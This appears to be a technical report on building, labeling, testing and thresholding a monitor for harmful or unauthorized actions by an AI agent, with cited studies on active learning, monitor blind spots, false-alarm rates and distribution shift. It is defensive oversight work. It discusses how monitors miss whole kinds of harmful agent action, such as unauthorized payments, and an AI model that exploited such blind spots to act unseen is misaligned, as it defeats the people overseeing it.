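The first labeled set also has to include some dangerous examples so that the monitor can learn to recognize them. Developers often find these by keyword search, which returns only part of what they want. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception with the seemingly precise phrase "birth control", which returns articles that lean heavily toward Catholic views on the subject. If the company searched its logs for "I didn't ask for that", it would find only the harmful actions that users noticed.

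Keyword searches cannot find some harms. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a problem at Google in which an advertisement is offensive only when it appears next to a particular search query. A search through the advertisements alone would not find such cases. Unauthorized actions are similar, because whether a payment is harmful depends on what the user said earlier.

### How a monitor can keep its blind spot

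Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning corrects a biased first set. They started each run with 100 labeled texts, half of them from the target class, and took all the target examples from one subgroup. In the news collection, the target was articles on world affairs or sports, and the first set had none on sports. In a collection of social media comments, the target was hate speech against any religious group, and the first set had only hate speech against Muslims. They then used each selection rule to pick ten more batches of 100 texts to label. They repeated every run 25 times and measured recall separately on the subgroups they had left out.

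| Selection rule | News: F1 | News: recall on omitted subgroup | Hate speech: F1 | Hate speech: recall on omitted subgroups | Hate speech: recall on included subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 56% | 0.13 | 17% | 49% |
| Uncertainty (least confidence) | 0.73 | 90% | 0.06 | 2% | 10% |
| Disagreement (BALD) | 0.68 | 87% | 0.10 | 9% | 23% |
| Spread over the pool (Core-Set) | 0.69 | 90% | 0.10 | 16% | 30% |
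| Uncertainty and diversity (BADGE) | 0.71 | 91% | 0.12 | 10% | 22% |
| Contrast with labeled neighbors (CAL) | 0.70 | 86% | 0.12 | 14% | 20% |
| Discriminative (DAL) | 0.63 | 91% | 0.16 | 55% | 53% |
| Discriminative, balanced by running it on each predicted class | 0.67 | 91% | 0.18 | 37% | 34% |
| Discriminative, balanced by trimming the larger class | 0.72 | 90% | 0.14 | 12% | 29% |

The biased start hardly mattered on the news articles, because sports articles are easy to recognize once a few have labels. Every rule for choosing examples beat random selection on this dataset.

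On hate speech, uncertainty sampling did worse than picking at random. Of the 63 test comments attacking the omitted groups, the monitor trained with uncertainty sampling caught about one on average, compared with about 35 for discriminative selection. The likely reason is the same as in the invented payment example. A monitor that has seen only anti-Muslim hate speech is confident that comments about other religions aren't part of the target, so uncertainty sampling rarely selects them. Discriminative selection found 101 target comments, 94 of which attacked the omitted groups. Uncertainty sampling found 69, of which 39% attacked those groups.

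Most of this does not show up in F1 scores. BADGE caught 15% of all the hate speech in the test and discriminative selection caught 54%, yet their F1 scores were 0.12 and 0.16, and neither was significantly below the best score of 0.18. All the monitors raised so many false alarms that F1 stayed low regardless of how much hate speech they caught. F1 also weights each subgroup by its size, so a monitor can miss several small subgroups completely with little effect on its score. A company that looked only at overall F1 could easily choose a selection rule that never picks examples about payments for labeling.

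This is one experiment with two collections and one small language model, and its result on unfamiliar subgroups comes only from the hate speech collection. Like discriminative selection, Core-Set looks for examples far from the labeled ones without using the monitor's scores, but it recovered no more of the omitted groups than random selection, and Silcock and Löwe can't explain why. In the news collection, discriminative selection found only 83 target articles, compared with 219 for uncertainty sampling, and its F1 was also lower.

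The results on the two collections suggest choosing between the rules by checking how often the monitor's flags are correct. When most of them are wrong, its scores are a poor guide to what people should label next. Among unlabeled news articles that the monitor predicted to be in the target class, 50% to 60% were, compared with about 10% for hate speech.

### Small budgets and large ones

Hacohen and colleagues argue for labeling typical examples when the budget is small and examples the model is uncertain about when the budget is large. In their theory, they divide the data into an easy region and a hard region, each with its own classifier, and work out where one more label would reduce the total error most.

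In a rescaled version of their example, easy cases make up 80% of the data, and the error on them after n labels is e^(−n/10). Hard cases need ten times as many labels to reach the same error, so their error is e^(−n/100). With 20 labels spread in proportion, 16 on easy cases and 4 on hard ones, another easy label lowers the total error about eight times as much as another hard one. With 100 labels spread in the same proportion, the easy cases are almost fully learned, and another hard label lowers the total error about 60 times as much as another easy one. Hard labels become more useful than easy ones at about 47 labels.

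The point at which hard examples become better to label than typical ones depends on the shape of the learning curve. Under the a_k/n_k model used earlier, hard cases should get extra labels at any budget. Under the half-gain curve that Checkervarty fitted to probes, with k equal to 1 and the same mix of easy and hard cases, the switch comes at about eight times the half-gain size of easy cases. If that size is 7 to 17, the switch comes at roughly 55 to 135 labels per kind. The company will have 20 per kind after its first order, so typical examples are still better under this curve.

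The experiments support the theory for small budgets. Hacohen and colleagues tested their clustering method, which selects typical examples, on several image collections, adding between one and ten labels per category in each round. Their method gave large gains over random selection, while the other active learning methods did no better than random and sometimes worse. This was also true for a linear classifier trained on a pretrained network's features, which is close to an activation probe. The most striking result used only ten labels in total, for ten image categories, and a training method that also learns from unlabeled images. Accuracy was 93.2% with typical examples, 39.4 points higher than with random ones.

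Uncertainty sampling seems to fail at first because uncertain examples are the wrong ones to start with, not just because a barely trained model can't tell what it is unsure about. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by choosing examples with uncertainty estimates from a network trained on every label in the collection. These estimates were better, but choosing uncertain examples with them worked even worse.

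Most of these image collections had categories of equal size. But in a pool where one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the most typical transcripts are all routine, and labeling them would teach the monitor nothing about harm. So the company should apply the method to the transcripts that at least one of its ten inexpensive models flags as suspicious, together with the staged ones.

Earlier theory often assumed that the classifier choosing the examples was already trained and used none of the labeling budget. In *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, Cui and Lu (2026) counted its training labels against that budget. When the budget was small and a good classifier was already available, it was better to label examples far from the decision boundary, in line with the advice to start with easy ones. When the first classifier's training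 labels came out of the budget, this policy was consistently worse than labeling examples near the boundary, because it reinforced the first classifier's mistakes. Choosing examples by typicality avoids this problem because it requires no classifier.

Their analysis also shows that error is lowest when the random first set is of intermediate size, both in simulations and on a set of chest X-rays that clinicians had labeled for pneumonia. If the first set is too small, the classifier trained on it selects poor examples, and if it is too large, little money remains to label the examples selected. The final classifier should train on the first set as well as the selected examples, because discarding those first labels can noticeably reduce accuracy. In one setting, a mixture of examples near the decision boundary and far from it worked better than either kind alone.

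*Active Learning on a Budget* gives no way to tell in advance whether a budget counts as small. A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), compares a small-budget rule and a large-budget rule with random selection at the current budget, then chooses one type. The choices stayed the same when the researchers substituted other rules of each type. The company could run such a test with 120 labels, but the differences would probably be too noisy to trust.

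### When hard cases get the worst labels

Uncertainty sampling picks hard cases, which are more often mislabeled, so it could fill the training set with wrong labels. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested this with logistic regression, the same sort of classifier as a simple probe, on three small datasets: breast tumors, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. Each run began with 20 correct labels and added five at a time up to 120. Uy flipped up to 30% of the added labels, either at random or more often for hard cases, and repeated every comparison 100 times.

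With correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points over the run. On the tumor data, wrong labels on hard cases reduced this advantage more than random mistakes did, with an extra loss of about 1 point at most of the error rates. The other two datasets showed no such effect. Uncertainty sampling kept an average advantage on all three datasets, even with 30% of labels wrong.

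Uy also compared errors on hard cases with random errors, setting the random error rate so that about the same share of the selected examples had wrong labels. The errors on hard cases did no detectable extra harm, and on the telescope data they sometimes did less harm than the random ones. So when bad labels hurt uncertainty sampling, the more likely cause is that it collects more of them. Paying for a second opinion on the selected cases is a sensible remedy. But these errors were artificial, and the misunderstandings that real generalists share could be worse.

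Another result from the same study is more worrying for monitors. On the telescope data with correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy but lowered recall at every fixed false positive rate Uy checked.

| Measure after 120 correct labels | Change from using uncertainty sampling, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | +1.1 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | −3.2 |
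| Recall at a 2% false positive rate | −5.2 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | −8.3 |
| Recall at a 10% false positive rate | −9.2 |

This may be because labels near the boundary teach a classifier where to divide the two classes but little about how to rank the clearer cases, and that ranking matters more at a strict threshold. Whatever the cause, the company should judge each selection rule by recall at the low false positive rate its monitor will need.

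### Where selection has saved labels

Of the favorable cases, the Google ad-safety classifiers mentioned earlier are the most similar to a monitor. In joejoe1313's description, a language model first labels a large pool of examples. The developers then cluster the examples, look for places where those labeled violations and those labeled harmless overlap, and send only these confusing examples to experts. They retrain the model on the experts' verdicts and repeat the process until its agreement with the experts stops improving.

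In this comparison, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels. That is a 220- to 400-fold reduction, much smaller than the headline figure of 10,000-fold. For the larger model, with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with experts improved by 55% to 65%. The comparison changed both the examples and the people labeling them. Some of the gain must come from using experts, but we can't tell how much without a version in which experts labeled random examples.

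An older result from mathematics separates the two better. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models to judge each step of a written solution. A small reward model chose which solutions to label, mostly ones that looked convincing but had wrong answers, and a large reward model labeled them in place of humans. With the same labeler, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the small model between rounds made the process unstable, and the researchers could not find out why.

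*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used an expensive model to label only the solutions for which its reward model's predictions were uncertain. With about half the labels, the reward model did as well as one trained on the fully labeled dataset.

The 2023 method is easy to apply to staged transcripts. Lightman and colleagues could find confident mistakes because they already knew the right answers to the problems. The company likewise knows which of its staged transcripts contain a harmful action, so it can find the harmful ones that its monitor confidently passes and add them to the training set without paying for labels.

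### The pool is a guess about deployment

All of these rules select from a pool that the company assembled before launch. If no transcript in the pool shows an agent negotiating a contract, no rule can select one. Even discriminative selection recovered the omitted hate speech only because the pool contained so much of it, with 240 of the 424 target comments in the training data coming from the omitted groups. An expert who understands the product might do better by thinking of a kind of transcript the pool lacks than by labeling another hundred from the same pool.

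The unlabeled pool can cover a much broader guess at future traffic than the labeled set, because unlabeled transcripts cost so little. The company can combine sessions from its own staff, test runs, published agent logs and synthetic transcripts without deciding in advance which matter. After launch, it can replace these with real traffic.

This seems right about breadth, but a larger pool won't necessarily have the right proportions. Also, if the pool mixes sources and all the labeled transcripts came from staff, discriminative selection would pick synthetic ones just for their style. Running the rule separately on each source avoids this. The company still needs the list of kinds it wrote at the start, whatever pool it uses.

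*AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) studied what to label once real data arrives. The pool mixed familiar images, images of familiar objects with added noise, and images from outside the known categories. For the company, the equivalents would be ordinary transcripts, known kinds of transcript in a new format, and new kinds.

Labeling the most unfamiliar images was wasteful, because 413 of 500 came from new categories and few showed familiar objects under noise. *AHA* instead uses half the budget to find the level of unfamiliarity at which images from known and new categories are about equally common, and the other half to label images around that level. With 500 labels, the resulting detector mistook 4.7% of new-category images for familiar ones, compared with 8.5% after labeling the most unfamiliar images.

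Random selection did surprisingly well in another *AHA* test, which used 1,000 labels. The best earlier method, which used no human labels from the new data, mistook 37.2% of new-category images for familiar ones. Labeling random images cut this to 9.5%, and *AHA* cut it to 5.6%. Random labeling therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement. But at least a tenth of the images in this pool came from new categories, so random labeling was bound to find many of them. If only one transcript in 1,000 were of a new kind, selection would matter far more.

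A developer can protect against a bad selection rule by choosing part of every batch at random. Random selection isn't affected by the monitor's blind spots. On hate speech, it recovered more of the omitted groups than six of the eight selection rules did. It also gives every example in the pool a known chance of being labeled, which statistical methods require to correct estimates made with an imperfect classifier. Examples chosen by a rule overrepresent whatever the rule looks for, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the pool's.

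### Choosing the company's next 580 transcripts

About 60 of the company's 600 generalist labels go to planted mistakes, leaving 540 for new transcripts of the four kinds that generalists label well. That is 135 per kind on top of the first 20, enough that typical examples should no longer have the advantage. For infrastructure and payments, the company is buying only 20 more expert labels each, so typical examples should still have the advantage there.

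For each of those two kinds, the company can sort the suspicious and staged transcripts into 40 clusters using the activations its probe reads. At least 20 clusters will contain none of the 20 transcripts already labeled. An expert labels the most typical transcript from each of the 20 largest clusters without a label. The company can do this separately within the mixed and hard bands to keep the selection from favoring easy transcripts.

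The generalist labels can go out in three rounds of 180:

| How the company picks the transcript | Per round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor is uncertain, or the ten models disagree | 90 | 270 |
| Discriminative selection | 45 | 135 |
| Random | 45 | 135 |

No experiment has tested these proportions. The random quarter will probably contain no harmful transcripts at all. It is mainly useful for finding false alarms and unexpected kinds of work. A kind of session that makes up 2% of the pool has a 93% chance of appearing at least once among 135 random transcripts, while one that makes up 0.5% has only about a 50% chance.

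After each round, the company should check how many of the transcripts its monitor flagged were harmful. If only about one in ten was, as with hate speech, it should move labels from the uncertain group to discriminative selection. It should also train one monitor on the first order plus the random transcripts and another on the first order plus an equal number of selected ones, then compare their recall at its intended false positive rate. If the selected transcripts don't give higher recall, random selection within each kind is the better choice, because it is simpler and does less harm when the monitor is wrong.

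## Holding back labels for testing and for setting the alarm threshold

By now the company has spent its $30,000 on training labels. It could test the monitor on those same labels for free, but the result would be unreliable. Training has already fitted the monitor to those transcripts, so it looks better on them than it would on new ones. The company also picked many of them because they were hard or unfamiliar, which makes the monitor look worse, and nobody can tell which effect is larger.

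Ecologists have the same problem when they train classifiers to recognize animals in sound recordings and camera-trap photographs. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) warns that a threshold set on labels from uncertainty sampling will not suit the full stream of recordings. Few if any of the 164 studies it reviews counted test labels as part of the budget, which exaggerates the savings from active learning. In seven studies with a random baseline, active learning cut the number of training labels by 64% on average. With that reduction, a project that would otherwise need 300 training labels and 200 test labels would save only 38% of its labels overall.

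### Leaving a whole kind out of training

A fresh random sample from the six kinds avoids both distortions, but it can't show how the monitor will do on a kind it has never seen. Since the company doesn't know its deployment distribution, it needs a separate test for that:

1. Train the monitor on every kind except one.
2. Set the threshold using only the kinds in training.
3. Measure recall and the false positive rate on the kind left out.
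4. Repeat until every kind has had its turn, and report each result separately.
5. Train the monitor for actual use on all the kinds.

The threshold must not depend on the left-out kind, because the company will have to set its real threshold before any new kind appears.

Fomin tested probes for malicious prompts this way, but left out datasets instead of kinds. Across four models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower on left-out datasets than in the usual test. An average can hide much of this drop, because some purely harmless datasets are easy even when the probe hasn't trained on them. For one model, the gap was 8.4 points overall but 12.5 on the five datasets with a real mix of malicious and harmless prompts. *Latent Undertow* used the same procedure, and accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81% for the five probe designs.

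The procedure requires six extra training runs, which take little time for a probe but could be expensive for a fine-tuned language model. It needs no extra labels, because the same test cases can serve both tests. For the ordinary test, the company scores the payment cases with the monitor trained on all six kinds, and for the other test it uses a monitor trained without payment cases.

Suppose recall is 80% in the ordinary test and 60% on left-out kinds. If a quarter of the dangerous transcripts after launch belong to new kinds, overall recall should be about 75%. This estimate is a little pessimistic in one respect, because the final monitor learns from six kinds instead of five. But the company thought of all six kinds itself, and a kind it missed may differ more from those six than they differ from each other, which could easily lower recall by more than training on the sixth kind raises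 it.

### How much $20,000 can measure

The company could split the test money equally, buying generalist labels for 1,000 harmless cases at $10 per case and expert labels for 100 dangerous cases at $100 per case.

Suppose the monitor flags none of the harmless cases. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero. A monitor with a false positive rate of f passes all n harmless cases with probability (1 − f)^n, and setting this to 5% gives

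f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If the monitor flags none of 1,000 cases, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If it flags three, the measured rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.87%.

For a recall of r measured on m dangerous cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/m). With 80% recall on 100 cases, that is 7.8 percentage points.

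| Test cases | Cost | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| 167 harmless, none flagged | $1,670 | False positive rate below 1.8% |
| 1,000 harmless, none flagged | $10,000 | False positive rate below 0.3% |
| 10,000 harmless, none flagged | $100,000 | False positive rate below 0.03% |
| 17 dangerous | $1,700 | Recall of 80%, give or take 19 points |
| 100 dangerous | $10,000 | Recall of 80%, give or take 8 points |
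| 400 dangerous | $40,000 | Recall of 80%, give or take 4 points |

The rows with 167 and 17 cases show what each kind gets if the company spreads its test cases evenly across kinds. Measuring recall to within 8 points on every kind would take 600 dangerous cases and cost $60,000, the company's whole budget. The company can therefore measure overall recall fairly well, but it will notice a problem with a particular kind only if the monitor does very badly on it.

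These margins assume that the cases are independent. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) shows that the alarm threshold can be too lenient when they aren't. The study looked at when a hospital could accept a model's answers to medical image questions without review, with 95% confidence that at most 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. Five models answered every question. Counting all five answers as independent evidence let one probe accept 26.9% of the answers on one dataset, but slightly more than 20% of the answers accepted on the test questions were wrong. Counting each question once cut the share accepted to 6.0%.

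The company could make the same mistake by staging ten incidents and having a language model write ten versions of each. If the monitor's results on versions of the same incident have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 transcripts are only as informative as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27, independent ones. The margin of error on recall grows from 8 percentage points to 15, so a hundred different incidents would be a much better test.

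### How many of the alarms are real

Recall and the false positive rate don't say how many alarms will be real, because that also depends on prevalence. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F, the share of alarms that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The table applies this to a million transcripts and a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Prevalence | Dangerous transcripts | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
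|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,970 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 2,997 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

If checking an alarm takes $10 of a person's time, each caught incident costs about $14 at a prevalence of 1% and $385 at 0.01%. Paying $385 to stop a large unauthorized payment might still be worthwhile. But reviewers who see 37 or 38 false alarms for every real one will probably stop reading carefully, and a monitor that blocks actions automatically would anger customers. The same monitor could still make a good first filter. If a slower monitor rechecked the alarms, dismissing 95% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the real ones, 72 real alarms and 150 false ones would remain, so about a third would be real.

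The share of alarms that are correct on the test set can be misleading because it depends on how common dangerous cases are in that set. With 100 dangerous cases and 1,000 harmless ones, the prevalence is 9%, and if a monitor catches 80 of the dangerous cases and raises three false alarms, about 96% of its alarms are correct. The company should ignore that figure and calculate the share for several plausible prevalences.

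At a prevalence of 0.01%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008% for half of the alarms to be real. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 37,500 harmless cases, even if the monitor raised no false alarms on them. Generalist labels for those cases would cost about $375,000.

The company also can't work out the prevalence by counting alarms. If the monitor flags 0.31% of traffic, the prevalence could be 0.01% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, or 0.14% with a false positive rate of 0.2%. The company's 1,000 harmless cases are too few to distinguish between those two false positive rates, so it will have to label some of the alarms raised after launch.

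A threshold set to control an error rate can also fail to do so when prevalence changes. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this on five text datasets, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news and recognizing hate speech. They set each model's threshold so that the model would accept about 80% of its own answers. Then they resampled the test data to change how common each class was, without changing the texts within a class. The error rate among accepted answers rose by at most 2.3 points for any model when averaged over many moderate shifts, but one shift raised it by 35 points.

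Their classes were far more common than harmful agent actions, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to monitors. The warning still applies, because the error rate among accepted answers depends on the mix of classes, just as the share of alarms that are real depends on the mix of dangerous and harmless cases. Recall and the false positive rate each cover only one class, so they stay the same if only the prevalence changes, which makes them better figures to measure before launch.

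### Setting the threshold

The obvious way to set a threshold is to choose the most permissive one that keeps the error rate within the limit on some labeled examples. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this with a 20% limit, the threshold exceeded the limit on the test questions in 409 of 778 cases. A threshold that only just passes has often passed by luck. They also tried a stricter method, which compares 100 candidate thresholds and keeps one only if its error rate is below the limit by a safe statistical margin. Those thresholds exceeded the limit in 1 of 210 cases, but the method often finds no acceptable threshold.

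The company can apply the same caution more simply by setting a stricter threshold. Suppose it wants a false positive rate of at most 1% and has 1,000 harmless cases. If it picks the threshold that flags 10 of them, the true rate will exceed 1% about half the time. If the threshold flags only four, the company can be about 97% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

The same 1,000 cases can set the threshold and bound the false positive rate, as long as the company fixes the number four in advance. The dangerous cases play no part in setting the threshold, so they still give a fair measure of recall. That stops being true if the company sees disappointing recall and then tries a more permissive threshold. The bound applies only to traffic like the 1,000 cases, so the company should check the threshold on left-out kinds.

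### Dividing labels between training and calibration

Calibration here means setting the threshold, or adjusting a monitor's scores to match how often it is right. It uses labels that could have been used for training. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured this trade-off with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They had already trained the probes on questions about everyday photographs. They could use all the new medical labels to set the threshold, or use some of them to train a new probe.

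On one dataset, using all 1,000 labels to set the threshold let the probe accept 6.8% of answers within the error limit. Using half of them for training instead raised this to 37.6%. With 500 labels, an even split let the probe accept 9.8% on average, but it produced a usable threshold in only two of five random draws. Using a quarter for training and the rest for the threshold raised the average to 14.5% and produced a usable threshold in four of the five draws. At the largest budgets, the even split had a higher average than an uneven one in nine of ten comparisons.

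Those results cover five models sharing one threshold. For a single model that already had a good probe, training a new one could waste labels. With 500 labels, one such model could accept 48.7% of its answers when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when half were used to train a new probe.

These results suggest that the company should reserve a large share of a small budget for calibration, and an even larger share if it starts with a monitor that already works. The exact proportions probably won't carry over. The medical thresholds needed expensive labels for both right and wrong answers, while a threshold for the false positive rate needs only harmless cases, which cost a tenth as much as dangerous ones. A 20% error limit is also very loose. At 5%, none of the 462 combinations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried had a usable threshold.

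Developers also need labels for choosing between monitors. If ten monitors all have a true recall of 80%, and developers measure each on its own set of 100 dangerous cases, the highest-scoring one will appear to have a recall of about 86%. The overestimate is smaller when developers test all ten on the same cases, because the monitors will miss many of the same ones, but it doesn't disappear. This is why Google's team kept separate validation data for choosing among its Gemini probes.

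*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) splits labels into three groups to build a panel of up to seven language models that judge text together. It uses the first group to rank the models, the second to fit the formula that combines their verdicts, and the third to choose which panel to use. The paper suggests dividing the labels 1:2:1. With totals of 500 to 1,400 labels, three other divisions changed the panel's mean squared error by at most 0.002. In a separate check on one of four datasets, moving labels from ranking the models to choosing the panel cut the error from 0.196 to 0.184.

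So the company should keep these purposes separate but needn't worry much about the ratio. It has only a few monitors to compare and can use its first 120 expert labels for that, training on some, testing on the rest, and rotating which ones are held out. The finding is less relevant to the final test, because Zhu and colleagues kept another 200 to 600 labels outside the budget for theirs, and because mean squared error is a poor guide to whether a monitor raises false alarms on 0.3% or 1% of harmless transcripts.

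Results also look too good when a developer chooses settings using labels that aren't counted in the budget. Iqbal and colleagues first trained classifiers on as few as 100 labels but chose the settings with a full development set. For financial news, that set had 775 examples, nearly eight times the smallest budget. They then repeated the experiment with a fifth of each budget set aside for choosing settings. At 100 labels, one classifier's average F1 score across the financial news classes fell from 64.3 to 51.0.

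The rerun also changed how long the classifiers trained, so the extra labels may not explain the whole drop. On two datasets with many classes, scores at 1,000 labels rose by more than 20 points. The main conclusion for the two standard classifiers, roughly how many labels each needed to beat a commercial model, didn't change. Still, the company should be most suspicious of results obtained with a few hundred labels. For any published finding that 100 labels were enough, it should check how many more were used to choose the settings.

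### Choosing test cases without biasing the result

Active testing applies the idea of active learning to test labels. The developer labels the cases that will reveal the most about the monitor's performance, then corrects the estimate for the bias this selection introduces. McEwen and colleagues also describe versions that stop collecting labels once the estimate is precise enough.

Suppose the company has a pool of 10,000 transcripts and wants to know how often its monitor is wrong. The monitor disagrees with at least one of the company's ten inexpensive models on 1,000 of them. An expert labels a random 100 of these disputed transcripts and a random 90 of the other 9,000, and finds that the monitor is wrong on 20 of the first group and none of the second. Each disputed transcript had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each mistake found there stands for ten. The estimate is therefore 200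 mistakes in 10,000 transcripts, or 2%. Counting every label equally would give 20/190, or 10.5%, which is too high because disputed transcripts make up more of the sample than of the pool.

In general, if case i had a probability p_i of selection from a pool of N, the unbiased estimate of the error rate is

(1/N) Σ (mistake_i / p_i),

where the sum runs over the labeled cases and mistake_i is 1 if the monitor was wrong and 0 if it was right.

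If the monitor's true error rate is 20% on disputed transcripts and 0.1% on the rest, these 190 labels are as informative as about 820 labels on randomly chosen transcripts. If the error rate on the rest is 1%, the 190 labels are only as informative as about 270 random ones. One mistake among the 90 undisputed transcripts would count as 100 mistakes and raise the estimated error rate from 2% to 3%. The method therefore works best when the ten models disagree with the monitor on nearly everything it gets wrong.

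Weighting can't help if the selection rule could never have picked some of the cases. Many active learning rules take only the highest-scoring examples, so the rest have no chance of being selected. McEwen and colleagues consider the correction fragile in practice and recommend a separate, representative test set as the dependable alternative. The company can get most of the benefit by dividing its pool into two or three groups and sampling at random within each, as in the example.

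The company can estimate the false positive rate even more simply, by labeling only the transcripts its monitor flags, because almost every transcript in real traffic is harmless. Suppose it has 20,000 unlabeled transcripts from its own staff. The monitor flags 66, and experts find that 50 of them are harmless. The estimated false positive rate is then 50/20,000, or 0.25%, and the true rate is probably between 0.19% and 0.33%. Labeling the 66 transcripts costs $6,600 and gives a far more precise estimate than labeling 1,000 random transcripts for $10,000. This shortcut doesn't work for recall, because any dangerous transcripts the monitor missed are among the 19,934 it passed, which remain unlabeled.

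The company can therefore improve on an equal division of its $20,000:

| Test cases | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff transcripts that the monitor flags, labeled by experts | 66 | $6,600 |
| Different dangerous incidents, 18 of each kind, labeled by experts | 108 | $10,800 |
| Harmless look-alikes from the four kinds that generalists label well | 100 | $1,000 |
| Harmless look-alikes for infrastructure and payments, labeled by experts | 16 | $1,600 |

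The dangerous cases are still enough to measure a recall of 80% to within 8 points. The look-alikes check for false alarms too rare to show up in the staff transcripts, such as an alarm raised when the agent deletes exactly the files a user asked it to delete. If staff rarely use the agent for payments, the company should also stage some routine payments.

The company can then reuse the same cases to test the monitor on each kind of work after training it on the other five. For each run, it can set the threshold to flag the same 0.33% of staff transcripts from those five kinds. Suppose the monitor catches 14 of the 18 dangerous payments after training on all six kinds but only 6 after training on the other five. That drop is too large to be explained by chance, and it suggests that the monitor would miss many harmful actions in a kind of work it had never seen. The company could still launch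 the monitor for the six kinds, but it should have a person approve the agent's riskier actions whenever customers start using the agent for a new kind of work.

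## Keeping money for labels on real traffic

The company has tested its monitor and has $10,000 left. It could buy more training labels now, which would improve the monitor from its first day, or wait and label transcripts from real customers, which may improve it more.

The a_k/n_k model used earlier shows when waiting is worthwhile. With a_k at 20, a monitor trained on 300 labels has an error rate of 6.7%, and another 100 labels before launch would lower it to 5%. If a label on real traffic is worth three pre-launch labels, 100 labels after launch would lower it to 3.3%. Waiting then leads to fewer errors over the first year if the company gets those labels within 26 weeks of launch. If a real label is worth only two pre-launch labels, the deadline is about 19 weeks. If it is worth one or less, waiting leads to more errors.

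### Adding real labels to 8,000 synthetic ones

The best evidence on how much real labels help comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then messages that someone in each situation might send. The messages varied in language, tone and length. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with middling ratings, which left about 8,000.

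The researchers tested the probes on six outside collections, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and sessions in which a model used tools. All but the tool sessions came from real sources. GPT-4o labeled these collections too. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic conversations but about 0.92 on the outside collections. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases there. For four of the six collections, the researchers had further examples from the same source, and they continued training the probe on those. McKenzie and colleagues report these averages:

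| Examples from the target collection | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.94 |
| 256 | above 0.97 |

Adding 32 target examples removed about a third of the ranking errors that remained after training on 8,000 synthetic ones, and adding 256 removed about two thirds. Even with 256 target examples, a probe trained on both kinds of data beat one trained on the target examples alone, although the advantage shrank as the number of target examples grew.

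Training on the synthetic data first and then making 20 more passes through the target examples worked slightly better than training on everything at once. This may be because 256 target examples made up only about 14% of the combined data, even though the researchers counted each one five times. A probe trains quickly enough that the company can try both methods.

Real examples can include cases that a developer would not think to write. A request for a stock price is trivial in most chats, but it is high-stakes when the agent supplies live trading information to a finance company. The probes missed many such cases in the tool sessions.

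The company should expect a smaller gain because half of the target examples were high-stakes, whereas 256 of its own transcripts chosen at random will probably contain no harmful actions. GPT-4o's labels also cost very little, while 256 expert labels would cost $25,600.

A prompted model can serve as the monitor while labels accumulate. Lu, Yao and colleagues write in *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later* that language models work well immediately but do not learn from new labels, while small trained models improve with expert labels but perform badly at first each time the data changes.

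### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong verdicts

After launch, the company will have far more transcripts than it can label, so it needs a way to notice when traffic has moved away from its six kinds. It could look for transcripts unlike any in its training data, but a monitor can classify those correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of the same images brightened by a factor of two. If half of the traffic were ordinary images and half were brightened ones, a perfect detector of brightened images would catch about three quarters of the classifier's mistakes, but four out of five of its alarms would be for images the classifier got right.

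### Testing for harmful shift without labels

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) presents a test meant to detect only the changes in inputs that could make a classifier less accurate. The test trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the original data and disagree with it as much as possible on a batch of new, unlabeled inputs. If a new classifier can disagree on many of the new inputs while still classifying the original examples correctly, the original data doesn't determine how to classify those inputs.

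Training must prioritize getting the original data right over disagreeing on the new inputs. With q new inputs, Ginsberg and colleagues give each disagreement 1/(q + 1) of the weight of one original example. If there are ten new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 10/11, less than getting a single original example right. They raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new inputs is clearly higher than the rate on a batch of familiar inputs. On images and tabular data, this test beat earlier ones, especially when it had very few new inputs, sometimes only ten.

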